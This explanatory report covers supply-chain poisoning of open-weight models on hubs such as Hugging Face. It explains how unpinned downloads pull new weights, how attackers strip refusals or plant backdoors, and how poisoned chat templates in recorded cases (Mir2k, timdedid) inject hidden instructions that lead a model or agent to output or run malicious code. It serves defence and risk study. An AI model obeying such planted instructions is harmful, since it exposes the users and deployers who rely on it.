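# Supply-chain poisoning of open-weight models: a trusted distilled model that a later update makes unsafe

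## Open-weight models and how an update reaches the people who run them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Companies, universities and hobbyists release these models on public sites called model hubs, of which Hugging Face is the best known, and other people build products on them. Supply-chain poisoning means tampering with something an organisation takes in from outside, so that the harm arrives through a channel the organisation already trusts. With open-weight models, this can happen slowly. A publisher (whoever controls the account that releases the model) can release a safe version, let it gain users, and later replace the files with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. A deployer, the person or organisation that runs the model in a product or service, may then load the replacement without deciding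 to, because widely used software fetches the newest version unless someone configures it not to. Some of these models have "distilled" in their names, which means that their makers trained them to imitate another, usually larger model. The larger model's reputation can lead people to trust the distilled one more.

### Weights and safety behaviour

A language model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, distinguishes a model's architecture, or skeleton, from its checkpoint, a particular set of weights for that architecture. Two checkpoints can share an architecture, a file name and a file size and still behave quite differently.

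Safety behaviour consists of the refusals and other limits on harmful output that a model learns in training. Developers usually add it late, using examples of requests the model should decline and acceptable ways to decline them. It is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and general knowledge, so there is no separate module that a user could inspect or lock. Further training can therefore weaken or remove it, and the altered model may still do ordinary work just as fluently.

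Deployers have a practical reason to rely on the model's own refusals. A company that rents a model over the internet often gets the provider's filters and abuse monitoring as part of the service, while a company that downloads the weights has to build any filters itself. A small firm with a homework helper for teenagers might build none because it tried some dangerous questions and the model refused them, but that test covers only the version the firm tried.

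### What a repository holds

A publisher releases a model on a hub as a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history. Hugging Face held 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, up from 2.43 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) collected a similar number, 2,942,466. The hub has since announced that it passed three million, if 0dev's *Hugging Face Surpasses 3 Million Models on Its Hub* is right. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users in 2025.

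Use is far more concentrated than those totals suggest. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and that of the 25 most downloaded models, thirteen date from 2022 and none from 2026. So a bad update to one old, familiar repository could reach more people than thousands of new malicious ones. But the download figures overstate the danger of an update removing a model's refusals. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and one of the most heavily used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has no refusals to lose because it only turns text into numbers for searching and comparing.

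A repository for a chat model typically contains:

- The weights, usually by far the largest files. Transformers prefers a format called safetensors. The older format, pickle, is insecure because opening such a file can run code hidden inside it. Safetensors closes that route, but it has no bearing on how the model behaves once loaded.
- A configuration, which gives the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and similar settings.
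- A tokenizer, the files that cut text into fragments and give each fragment a number.
- A chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads.
- Sometimes Python code, for architectures that the standard library lacks. In Transformers the user has to switch this on explicitly.
- A model card, the publisher's own description of the model's purpose, training data, test results and limits.

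The chat template is easy to overlook. A language model reads one continuous string, so for every request the template joins the turns of the conversation, marks who is speaking, and often puts a standing instruction at the top. A publisher who edits the template changes what the model reads, and possibly how it responds, without changing the weights.

Most people look first at the model card, which often contains little information. Erfan and colleagues ran an automated inventory tool over 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that the fields for limitations and responsible use were sparsely filled or empty.

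### Branches, commits and revisions

Hugging Face keeps model repositories in git, the version-control system that most programmers use for source code. Each time a publisher saves a change, git records the complete state of the repository as a commit, also called a revision, and labels it with a hash of 40 hexadecimal characters. Because hashes are long, git also lets people refer to commits by name. A branch is a name that moves forward as new commits arrive, and the default branch is called "main". A tag is a name, such as "v1.0", that a publisher attaches to one commit.

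When a publisher uploads new weights to "main", the old commit and its hash remain in the history, but "main" now points to the new commit, so anyone who requests "main" from then on gets the new files. The history shows which files changed, but not how a changed weight file affects the model's behavior.

### What happens when a program asks for a model by name

Most programs load a model with one line of code that names an account and a repository, for example "Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B". Hugging Face's examples for version 2.2.0 of its download library, from October 2026, use this form and specify no revision. This habit matters because 200,000 libraries depend on the download library, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025).

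Zitnik Lab's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, a copy of the library's code from before version 1.0, shows the order of events:

1. The library fills in the missing revision with a default. That default is the latest version on "main", as the download guide from Hugging Face confirms. The separate client for the R language also defaults to "main", according to R Documentation's *hub_download*.
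2. The library sends the hub a short request for information about the file. The reply contains the commit hash that "main" currently stands for, along with the file's own hash and size.
3. On the deployer's machine, the library keeps a small text file recording which commit "main" last meant. If the commit has changed, the library overwrites the record.
4. The library looks in its cache, the local folder of earlier downloads, for a file with the hash from the hub. The cache names files by their hashes, so an unchanged file is already there. A changed file is missing, and the library downloads it.
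5. The library makes a folder for the new commit, links the files into it, and hands the program the location. The program loads whatever is there.

Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* gives an example. A user downloads a file while "main" points to commit "aaaaaa", and the publisher then adds commit "bbbbbb". The next download updates the local record of "main" to "bbbbbb", leaving two folders on the machine, one per commit. The older files stay on disk, which helps anyone who later needs to go back to them.

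The sequence appears to work the same way in the current library. The library has gone through two major versions since the Zitnik Lab copy, so that code alone would be weak evidence, but *Hub Local Cache*, Hugging Face's current specification, describes the same local record, storage by hash and update of the record on download.

The update process never pauses for the deployer's approval, and the only visible signs of a new version may be a progress bar and a slower start.

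A server that already holds a model in memory keeps using the old weights until it reloads the model, for example after a crash or a routine restart. A machine added to handle heavy traffic loads the new weights when it starts, so two machines in one service can run different revisions at the same time. If the library cannot reach the hub, it loads the last commit it recorded for "main" from disk, so a network fault can delay the update until a later restart.

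A single load can mix revisions. A contributor to the Hugging Face forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* traced how Transformers fetches the configuration first, partly to learn the current commit, and then searches the cache for that commit's files. If a file is missing from the cache, the library requests it under the original branch name. If the publisher changed "main" between the two requests, the deployer could end up with an old configuration and new weights. The function that downloads a whole repository at once avoids this by fixing the commit at the start.

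When a program supplies a full commit hash instead of a branch name, the library uses the copy on disk, if there is one, without contacting the hub. Pinning, the practice of naming one approved revision, relies on this behavior. In *Loading models*, Hugging Face recommends pinning for repositories that contain custom code, because the code may have changed. The guide does not give this advice for weights, which can change in the same way.

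Not every program that runs models follows this exact path. Hugging Face lists Transformers and vLLM, a popular server for language models, among the software that depends on its Python library. It lists llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, as a separate application that uses the same cache layout. Even with the same layout, llama.cpp may check for new versions at different times, so a deployer would have to find out when each tool checks.

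### Quantised copies and mirrors

Many people never download the publisher's files. The original weights of a large model need more memory than a laptop has, so volunteers and companies make quantised copies, which store each number at lower precision. A common format is GGUF, which llama.cpp reads and which usually packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file. Other uploaders run mirrors, which repost the original files unchanged.

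Third parties make nearly all of these conversions. Of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen itself published 54, according to The AI Wire. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted 176,000 public GGUF models on the hub and said the monthly number of new ones had nearly doubled in the spring, from about 5,100 to 9,200. The community account Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivative models on the hub, according to a passage of the mid-year report that Constellation Research quotes. The report counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000.

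A product said to "run DeepSeek" could depend on three publishers and an app maker. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-GGUF, an entry in a dataset on Hugging Face, began as a Qwen model trained by Alibaba. The company DeepSeek trained it further to imitate its own R1 model, and Unsloth converted the result. A user may then run it through a desktop app such as Ollama or LM Studio.

Each extra account is another place where someone can swap the files. If an attacker took over the converter's account, the original repository would still look normal. Neither a malicious update to the original nor a later repair reaches an existing conversion until somebody converts the model again. Because quantisation rewrites the weights, the copy's digest (a short value computed from a file's bytes) will not match the original's, so a deployer cannot check whether the conversion was faithful by comparing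 digests.

### A dependency without readable source

Programmers have dealt with untrustworthy updates to software libraries for years. Some of what they learned also applies to models, but two of their habits work poorly there.

When a software library's maintainer releases a new version, anyone can compare its code with the old version line by line. Attackers do hide things in code, but reviewers can at least read it. Comparing two weight files gives billions of small numerical differences, and a person looking at them could not tell whether an update had improved the model's arithmetic or removed its refusals. Hugging Face's malware scan, which runs on every repository, does not solve this problem, because a model that has lost its refusals need not contain any malicious code.

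People who run open-weight models also need to keep a list of the models they use. A software project normally declares its libraries in a manifest, a file that package managers and security tools can read. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined how 401 open-source projects on GitHub handled their pre-trained models, and found that 52.6% used several. The projects scattered the model names across source code, configuration files and README files, seldom with much control over versions, and only 21.2% documented their models anywhere outside the code. In a typical project from the sample, someone who heard that a model had become unsafe would have to search the code to learn whether the project used it. All of these projects were public, and a company with strict internal rules may do better.

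*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) tracked 323 such projects across 4,988 releases. Developers changed their models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about one in seven, which is a third as often as they changed libraries. This low rate doesn't show that the weights stayed the same, because the study counted only models that developers added, removed or exchanged in the project itself. If a publisher puts new weights under the same name, the project's code doesn't change and the study doesn't count it. Developers also tended to add models without removing old ones, so the code can keep downloading whatever "main" currently holds long after anyone last checked the model's repository.

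## Who can turn a trusted model, and who is harmed

### From a sound release to discovery

In March, a hypothetical company that runs a tutoring service for children downloads a distilled model from a hub and tests it with a few hundred awkward questions about drugs, self-harm and sex. The model declines the dangerous ones and answers the rest in a way that suits a twelve-year-old, so the company puts it into the product. Nothing is wrong with the model yet, and an attacker has a good reason to start with a harmless model. According to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, people often look hardest at a component when they are first considering it, so they can miss a harmful change that comes later.

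The model then gains users. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation* describes attackers who publish from accounts with a history of legitimate projects and collect real downloads, stars and forks before they do any harm. Someone who checks the account will find nothing false in its record.

In September somebody uploads different weights under the same name. They may have edited the old weights, or they may have replaced them with a poisoned model trained separately, an attack that *AI Integrity* (2026) calls a "model swap". If the architecture and file names match, the tutoring company's code keeps working.

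The company receives the new weights when one of its servers restarts and fetches "main". Quantised copies change only when somebody converts the model again. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models whose makers deliberately removed refusals, found that some converters respond to users' requests instead of following publishers' releases. It also found that converted models stay available after the original repository disappears, so people could still download a harmful revision converted in its first week after the account that published it is gone.

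The first sign of a poisoned model may well be one odd answer. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who notice a questionable output may put it down to ordinary AI error and never suspect tampering. A parent might complain to the tutoring company, which might apologise, add a line to the model's instructions and keep using the same weights.

Researchers described the danger of updates before chatbots were common. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noted that a malicious language model could enter a product when developers build the system or when they update it. Models changed often even then (GPT-2 came out in stages, from 124 million parameters up to 1.5 billion), and tuning a live system often meant retraining it, so users would be tempted to accept an update without inspecting it closely. The attacker in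 this scenario altered only the weights, because anyone who compared the model with its specification would notice a changed architecture. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents already in service, where a bad update could make a trusted agent leak sensitive information.

### The xz-utils case

An attack on ordinary software has already followed these stages. The target was xz-utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch in October 2021 and kept doing useful work for more than two years. In 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the unpaid maintainer to hand over to someone new. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly.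 In February 2024 Jia Tan published a normal release that contained a hidden way to run commands on other people's machines. A developer, Andres Freund, exposed it about five weeks later.

The attacker hid the harmful code in binary test files, which are as hard to review as model weights. According to the project's notes, many of these files had no better source code than the files themselves. Such files are common enough that nobody was likely to review a few more carefully.

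Linux distributions gave xz's users some protection through a waiting period, which a program that loads "main" from a hub doesn't have. Debian and Fedora put new versions into unstable, testing or beta releases first, and Jia Tan and an apparent accomplice had to lobby for the new xz. Errors showed up in those early releases, and the attacker had to hurry out a disguised fix.

### Five ways to get control of the files

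In the simplest case, the publisher intends harm from the beginning. *SilentCall* (2026) assumes such an attacker, who trains and publishes the model and so controls its training data. It also assumes that users choose the model on benchmark scores and never examine the weights. The attacker needs patience and a model good enough to attract users, which can be a fine-tune or conversion of somebody else's. Every sign of trust stays intact, and even a signature, the cryptographic proof that the holder of a key approved the files, would be genuine because the account's rightful owner made the change.

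Other publishers start out honest but may later change their minds, come under pressure from an employer or a government, or sell their account or model. A buyer who gets the account's password takes over its name, followers and record, and outsiders see no change. An official transfer is more visible because the model moves to the new owner's name. But Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*), so programs keep working and the people who run them have no reason to check who owns the model.

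An attacker can also steal the publisher's account. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who steal a maintainer's password or access token (a string that lets a program act for the account) and upload to a widely used repository. The publisher's reputation, verified badge and download count stay the same. The attacks in the study use a model's Python code, which needs the user's permission to run, but new weights load without that permission. The real owner may still notice an upload they did not make.

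When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. Saraf and Balassiano illustrate this with an imaginary firm, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, requests for the model fail, so its users find out that something has changed. If it first transfers the model to a buyer and then deletes the account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the buyer's account. The redirect lasts until a stranger registers "DentalAI" and uploads a model under the old model's name, after which users get the stranger's model.

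This attacker needs only an unclaimed name that people still use. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that refer to such names, and showed that the method worked on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The attacker's model does not inherit the original's likes or commit history, but a program that loads a model by name checks neither.

The publisher's repository can also stay clean while users receive altered files. Siddiq and colleagues describe attackers who tamper with a mirror, a registry or a cache of stored downloads. A third-party converter, or someone who takes over its account, could also alter the files, and everything the deployer had checked about the original publisher would still be true. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that complex supply chains make it easier for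 a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour.

A few converters handle many models. In 10a Labs' survey, three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models, and one of them, RichardErkhov, hosted more than 26,000 models in total. Another, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face lets someone else register that name, the new owner could send their own files to any program that still requests the old ones.

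Breaking into the hub itself would be much harder, but it would do much more harm because the hub supplies the hashes, badges and download counts that people use to judge the models it hosts.

### Removing refusals or planting a backdoor

Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safeguards with enough further training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's ability survives this. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models of up to about eight billion parameters. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and counted only altered models that had lost at most a tenth of their score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Under the most effective tampering, all 21 scored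 above 0.74. Five of them had extra training meant to resist tampering, but it gave little protection. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did no better in a more limited test.

A malicious update can still include the improvement its publisher announces. If the publisher announces better arithmetic, a tutoring company that tests the model's arithmetic may find that it really has improved. Youssef and colleagues point out that model hubs do not verify whether a new version came from the training its publisher describes.

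To find out whether the refusals have gone, the company has to ask the new version the dangerous questions again. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) compared 20 modified models with five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, nearly all of them simple questions with no trickery. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. A short test would reveal a gap that wide, but an attacker who removed refusals on only one subject would be harder to catch.

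Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens a model's refusals. A publisher can therefore cause this by accident, so weaker refusals after an update would not prove malice.

An attacker who wants to get past such a test can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank whose language model decides on loans and always approves applicants who include certain words. The backdoored models that Zhang and colleagues built in 2020 behaved just like clean ones on ordinary inputs. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), file scanners cannot find a conditional behaviour in the weights because it looks like any other ability until its trigger appears. Ordinary tests may never include the trigger.

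If the tutoring company's model stopped refusing unsafe requests, it would expose any child who made one to an unsafe answer, but any parent who saw the conversation might notice. A backdoor could stay inactive for months and then affect only the people or requests the attacker had chosen.

### Unsafe models are already free

An attacker doesn't need to spend months earning trust just to get a model without refusals, because anyone can download one today. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models on Hugging Face by September 2025, from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026, excluding compressed copies. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that one popular method had been used to alter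 over 6,000 models, up from about 600 in 2024.

These counts are rough. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", but a role-playing model may still refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs discarded about 30% of the results from its own keyword search after sorting them. For comparison with the download total, a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

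The objection is right about people who want harmful output for themselves, but a malicious update harms deployers who do not want it. The tutoring company would never choose a model with "uncensored" in its name. It believes its model has safeguards, and may have built few of its own for that reason. An attacker can use a malicious update to put an unsafe model inside a product that parents already trust, which downloading an uncensored model would not achieve. Services seem to avoid uncensored models when they recognize them. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models.

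Youssef and colleagues rate vulnerability to maliciously edited models as low for companies that create or fine-tune models, medium for people who run them, and high for people who only see the output, partly because that last group has no information about where the output came from. The ratings are the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, but they fit the tutoring case fairly well. The company could check the repository's history if it thought to. The children talk to the model directly but have no way to know which model or revision it is. The developer of the original model may also suffer if people blame it for what someone else's altered copy did.

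Schools and public bodies could be in the same position as the company. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain calls for more rigorous assessment and procurement of models as governments come to rely on AI in education, healthcare and other services.

The objection still holds for some deployers. A service that uses a model only to sort documents never relied on its refusals, and neither did one that deliberately chose an uncensored model for writing fiction. A company that passes every answer through a separate filter would lose the protection of the model's refusals but still have the filter.

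Most criminals also have little reason to make a children's tutor unsafe, since a fraudster who needs scam emails can use an uncensored model instead. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines how criminals already use such models, and 10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 public applications built around them as explicitly malicious. The people who would bother with the tutor are those who want to hurt children or embarrass the company or the model's publisher, and there are probably fewer of them than people who would use a backdoor to steal data or get a loan. A deployer whose model handles money or private files therefore has more reason to worry about backdoors, while the tutoring company should first check that its model still refuses the requests it refused in the March tests.

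## Recorded cases on model hubs

### The Mir2k models

In November 2026 someone using the Hugging Face account Mir2k published two models, then changed them a few days later to try to infect users' computers. This is the closest recorded case to the tutoring company's, though the change came after days instead of months and the harm was malware.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) dates the Mir2k account's 14 repositories to 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected soon. The other two held GGUF files advertised as "uncensored". Mir2k uploaded these files on 22 and 24 November with ordinary chat templates, then replaced both templates on 26 November. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the account replaced them twice that day, about nine hours apart.

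The new templates added an instruction, not shown in the chat window, for the model to begin every answer with a line of code. A user who ran that line on a Windows machine would start a program that steals passwords and can watch the screen and webcam. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the program.

The program had been in the model files since the first upload, in a part that the software running the model ignores, although the templates were clean at first. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that people who downloaded early have the program too, but without the instruction that sets it off. Someone who saved the file by hand on 23 November would have had to download it again to get the harmful template, while software that checked "main" each time it loaded the model would have fetched it automatically.

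By 27 November one of the models had 1,488 downloads and the other 458. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and nobody knows how many users ran the line.

Mir2k's change confirms that a publisher can alter how a live model behaves within days of release by editing its template, while keeping the same name. A publisher could try to weaken a model's refusals the same way. Mir2k had no refusals to remove, since it offered the models as uncensored from the start. It had also earned very little trust, as its repositories were only four days old when it made the malicious edit. Unlike the tutoring company, the people who chose its models were looking for one without safeguards.

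### When Hugging Face removed them

A scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November found five malicious models, the two from Mir2k and three from an account called timdedid. Together they had 2,428 downloads. Düzgün (2026) published the results the next day through a project called Malspark, in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. All five models were still online when the report came out.

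Accounts differ on when Hugging Face disabled the models. The Hong Kong journalist 黃 dates the takedown to 29 November in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*. KIberblick queried Hugging Face's programming interface that day and found all five repositories disabled, but they could have been offline for some time by then. Faisal, who writes for a small outlet, had reported on 28 November that they were already disabled, with the download count at 2,807. Hugging Face therefore most likely disabled the models on 27 or 28 November, a day or two after Mir2k changed the templates.

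Someone had also uploaded a timdedid model to Ollama's own public model library. It remained there after the takedown and had 173 downloads on 29 November. KIberblick compared digests without downloading the model and found that the file was identical to one in Düzgün's report. Hugging Face also could not remove files that people had already saved to their own machines.

### The timdedid models

The three timdedid repositories held identical copies of a small Qwen model, aimed at people who work in computer security. They had 482 downloads by 27 November. Their template stays inactive until the user's message contains a phrase that begins many ordinary questions. It then inserts a fake system instruction for an AI agent to fetch a script from the internet and run it. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover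 the script, so its purpose is unknown.

This is a backdoor in the template instead of the weights. That makes it much easier to find, because a template is readable text and anyone who opened it could have seen the condition. Researchers had shown earlier that the method works. Düzgün credits the company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues with measuring the attack in 2026 on 18 models and four programs that run them.

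Nobody has reported that timdedid changed its templates after publishing them. The models seem to have been harmful from the start, so they provide no evidence about updates.

### What the scans could find

The scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories, a tiny share. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, and according to ThreatRoundup the scan read 572,184 chat templates. *Canary*, a separate audit of GGUF models on Hugging Face, looked for templates that hijack a model's behaviour without running any code, and counted 24 among about 185,000 models, which is also a small total. The two projects may have used different definitions, and some models may have been added or removed between the two scans.

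Neither project tested how the weights behave. Düzgün's tool checks templates and looks for bytes hidden in the file, and it can rebuild a clean copy with the weights unchanged. If a publisher replaced a model's weights with a version that no longer refused harmful requests and changed nothing else, the tool would not detect it. The scan is good evidence that this kind of malware was rare on Hugging Face in late November, but it doesn't measure how often publishers remove safety behaviour.

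Antivirus programs raised no alert on the live Mir2k files, even though they contained malware. The files' size may be part of the reason. KIberblick reads Hugging Face's documentation as limiting the hub's virus scan to files under 2 GB, and a nine-billion-parameter model, like one of Mir2k's, usually exceeds that even after quantisation.

### The fake privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. A repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon appeared on Hugging Face with an almost exact copy of OpenAI's model card. The copy differed only in telling users to run a script. On Windows the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, wrote in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*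 (2026) that the repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it in early May.

HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated the download and like counts. Of the 667 likes, 657 came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits, which is strong evidence that those likes were fake. HiddenLayer doesn't break down the 244,000 downloads in the same way, so it is unclear how many came from people. The privacy-filter campaign had about a hundred times as many downloads as the five models in Düzgün's report combined, but it did not necessarily reach a hundred times as many victims.

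The attackers could also change what the script did without editing the repository, because the script fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing site. Pinning one revision would not have protected a deployer from such changes, because that fixes the files in a repository but not anything those files download later.

HiddenLayer found nearly identical scripts in six other repositories, which an account called anthfu had uploaded on 24 April. Some of the suspicious accounts that liked the fake filter also followed anthfu. Most of the six repositories used the names of well-known models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One was called "Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF", which presents the file as a Qwen model trained to imitate Anthropic's Claude Opus. The attackers evidently expected people to look for a small model distilled from a well-known one. HiddenLayer does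 not say whether that repository contained a distilled model.

It is less clear who was behind the campaign. One of its web addresses also served a program that contacted a server known from an earlier attack on software developers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the malware in that attack is usually attributed to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns may be linked.

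This case illustrates the false reputation used in supply-chain poisoning, but little else about the attack. The attackers impersonated a trusted publisher and never released a sound model of their own. A model that only redacts text also has no refusals for an update to remove. The attackers gained in less than a day the popularity that the attacker in the tutoring example spends months earning.

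A campaign in late November 2026 faked popularity on a larger scale. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the security company JFrog found at least 3,501 pages for hosted apps on Hugging Face and 1,559 linked repositories on GitHub, all leading to malware that steals passwords. The attackers' accounts gave one another some 340,000 GitHub stars, roughly 200 per repository. They also set up at least 201 model repositories, some empty. The attackers created all the pages on a single day, but most of the 175 Hugging Face accounts they used for this dated from the year before. A deployer who checks an account's age as well as its popularity could still be fooled.

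### Abandoned and renamed accounts

An attacker who registers an abandoned name gets the previous owner's users, whereas Mir2k and anthfu had to attract their own. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explain how this happens in their work on deleted accounts. Their demonstrations on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services showed that a stranger's files can arrive under a trusted name, but not that any criminal has used the method.

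Legit Security, another security company, had described a related weakness in 2023 and called it AIJacking. After an owner renames an account, a stranger who registers the old name can receive the requests that programs still send to it, even if the owner hasn't deleted or sold anything. A company that rebrands could expose its users this way while its repository stays intact under the new name.

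In one respect, these findings are closer to the tutoring company's situation than Mir2k's models are, because the original model can be sound and widely used for years before anyone replaces it. The researchers were mainly concerned about attackers running code on other people's machines, but attackers could also distribute weights without refusals this way.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

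In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that intruders had broken into its production systems by uploading a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in its dataset-processing software. They reached some of the company's internal datasets and stole credentials for its cloud services and computing clusters. Hugging Face said that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out thousands of actions with almost no human involvement. The company's own monitoring helped expose the attack.

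An intruder with enough access to the hub could replace a model without breaking into its publisher's account. Hugging Face reported no sign of changes to public models, datasets or Spaces (the hosted apps), and it found no tampering when it checked its software supply chain. The investigation was still open at the time, and the company did not yet know whether the attack had affected customer or partner data.

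Hugging Face also closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. This advice is important for publishers because a stolen token can let someone else upload in their name. A deployer who had kept digests of its model files outside the hub could have checked for itself whether the files had changed.

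The intrusion shows that attackers can gain deep access to the service that everyone else's checks depend on. Based on the evidence available in July, these attackers did not use that access to poison a model.

### Older malware and openly uncensored models

Malware on model hubs is older than any of these incidents. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models whose files used the insecure pickle format and gave an outsider remote control of any machine that opened them. The files were deliberately malformed, and the hub's scanner reported an error without flagging the dangerous part. Judging by screenshots of the deleted pages, the models had been online for more than eight months, so a harmful file can go unnoticed for a long time, at least when few people have reason to look at it. Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs, who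 found the models, thought they looked more like a trial of a new technique than an attempt to pass for a popular model. The case differs from the attack covered in this report because it involved no trusted model and no later update.

Removing a model's safety behaviour is also common, but the people who do it normally say so. *FT*, The Insider's summary of an investigation by the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice, reports that users of one freely available tool have made more than 3,500 altered models with over 13 million downloads. The figures come from the tool's creator, who has an interest in making it look popular. The newspaper's journalists used the tool to remove the restrictions on Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin.

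Ten minutes of work would not deter someone who wants to poison a model that people already trust. But no publisher in these incidents quietly made the same change to a distilled model that others relied on.

Such a change would also be harder to discover than the attacks researchers have caught. HiddenLayer had a malicious script to examine, and Düzgün had readable templates and a program hidden in the files. A model that had only lost its refusals would contain none of these.

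## Judging the word "distilled" in a model's name

The tutoring company may have picked its model partly because the name includes "distilled." Distillation is a real training method, and an honest publisher uses the word to describe roughly how a model was made. But readers can infer very little from it about whether the model will refuse a dangerous request.

### How distillation works

Developers call the distilled model the student and the model it imitates the teacher. AI Engineer's history of distillation begins with Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1992. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the best-known form of the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

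Their version uses the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, giving less likely tokens a larger share.

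Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only three words can follow. The teacher scores Canberra at 5, Sydney at 3 and Melbourne at 1. The probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at a temperature of 1, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at a temperature of 2. The student can learn from these probabilities that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, whereas it would learn from ordinary text only that the next word is Canberra.

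Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. A common form is:

L = (1 − α) · (−ln q) + α · T² · Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / sᵢ)

- q is the student's probability, at a temperature of 1, for the word that really comes next.
- pᵢ and sᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i at the higher temperature. The sum is zero when they match exactly.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts compared with the real text.
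- T² makes up for a side effect of the temperature, which otherwise shrinks the teacher's influence on each training step by about that factor.

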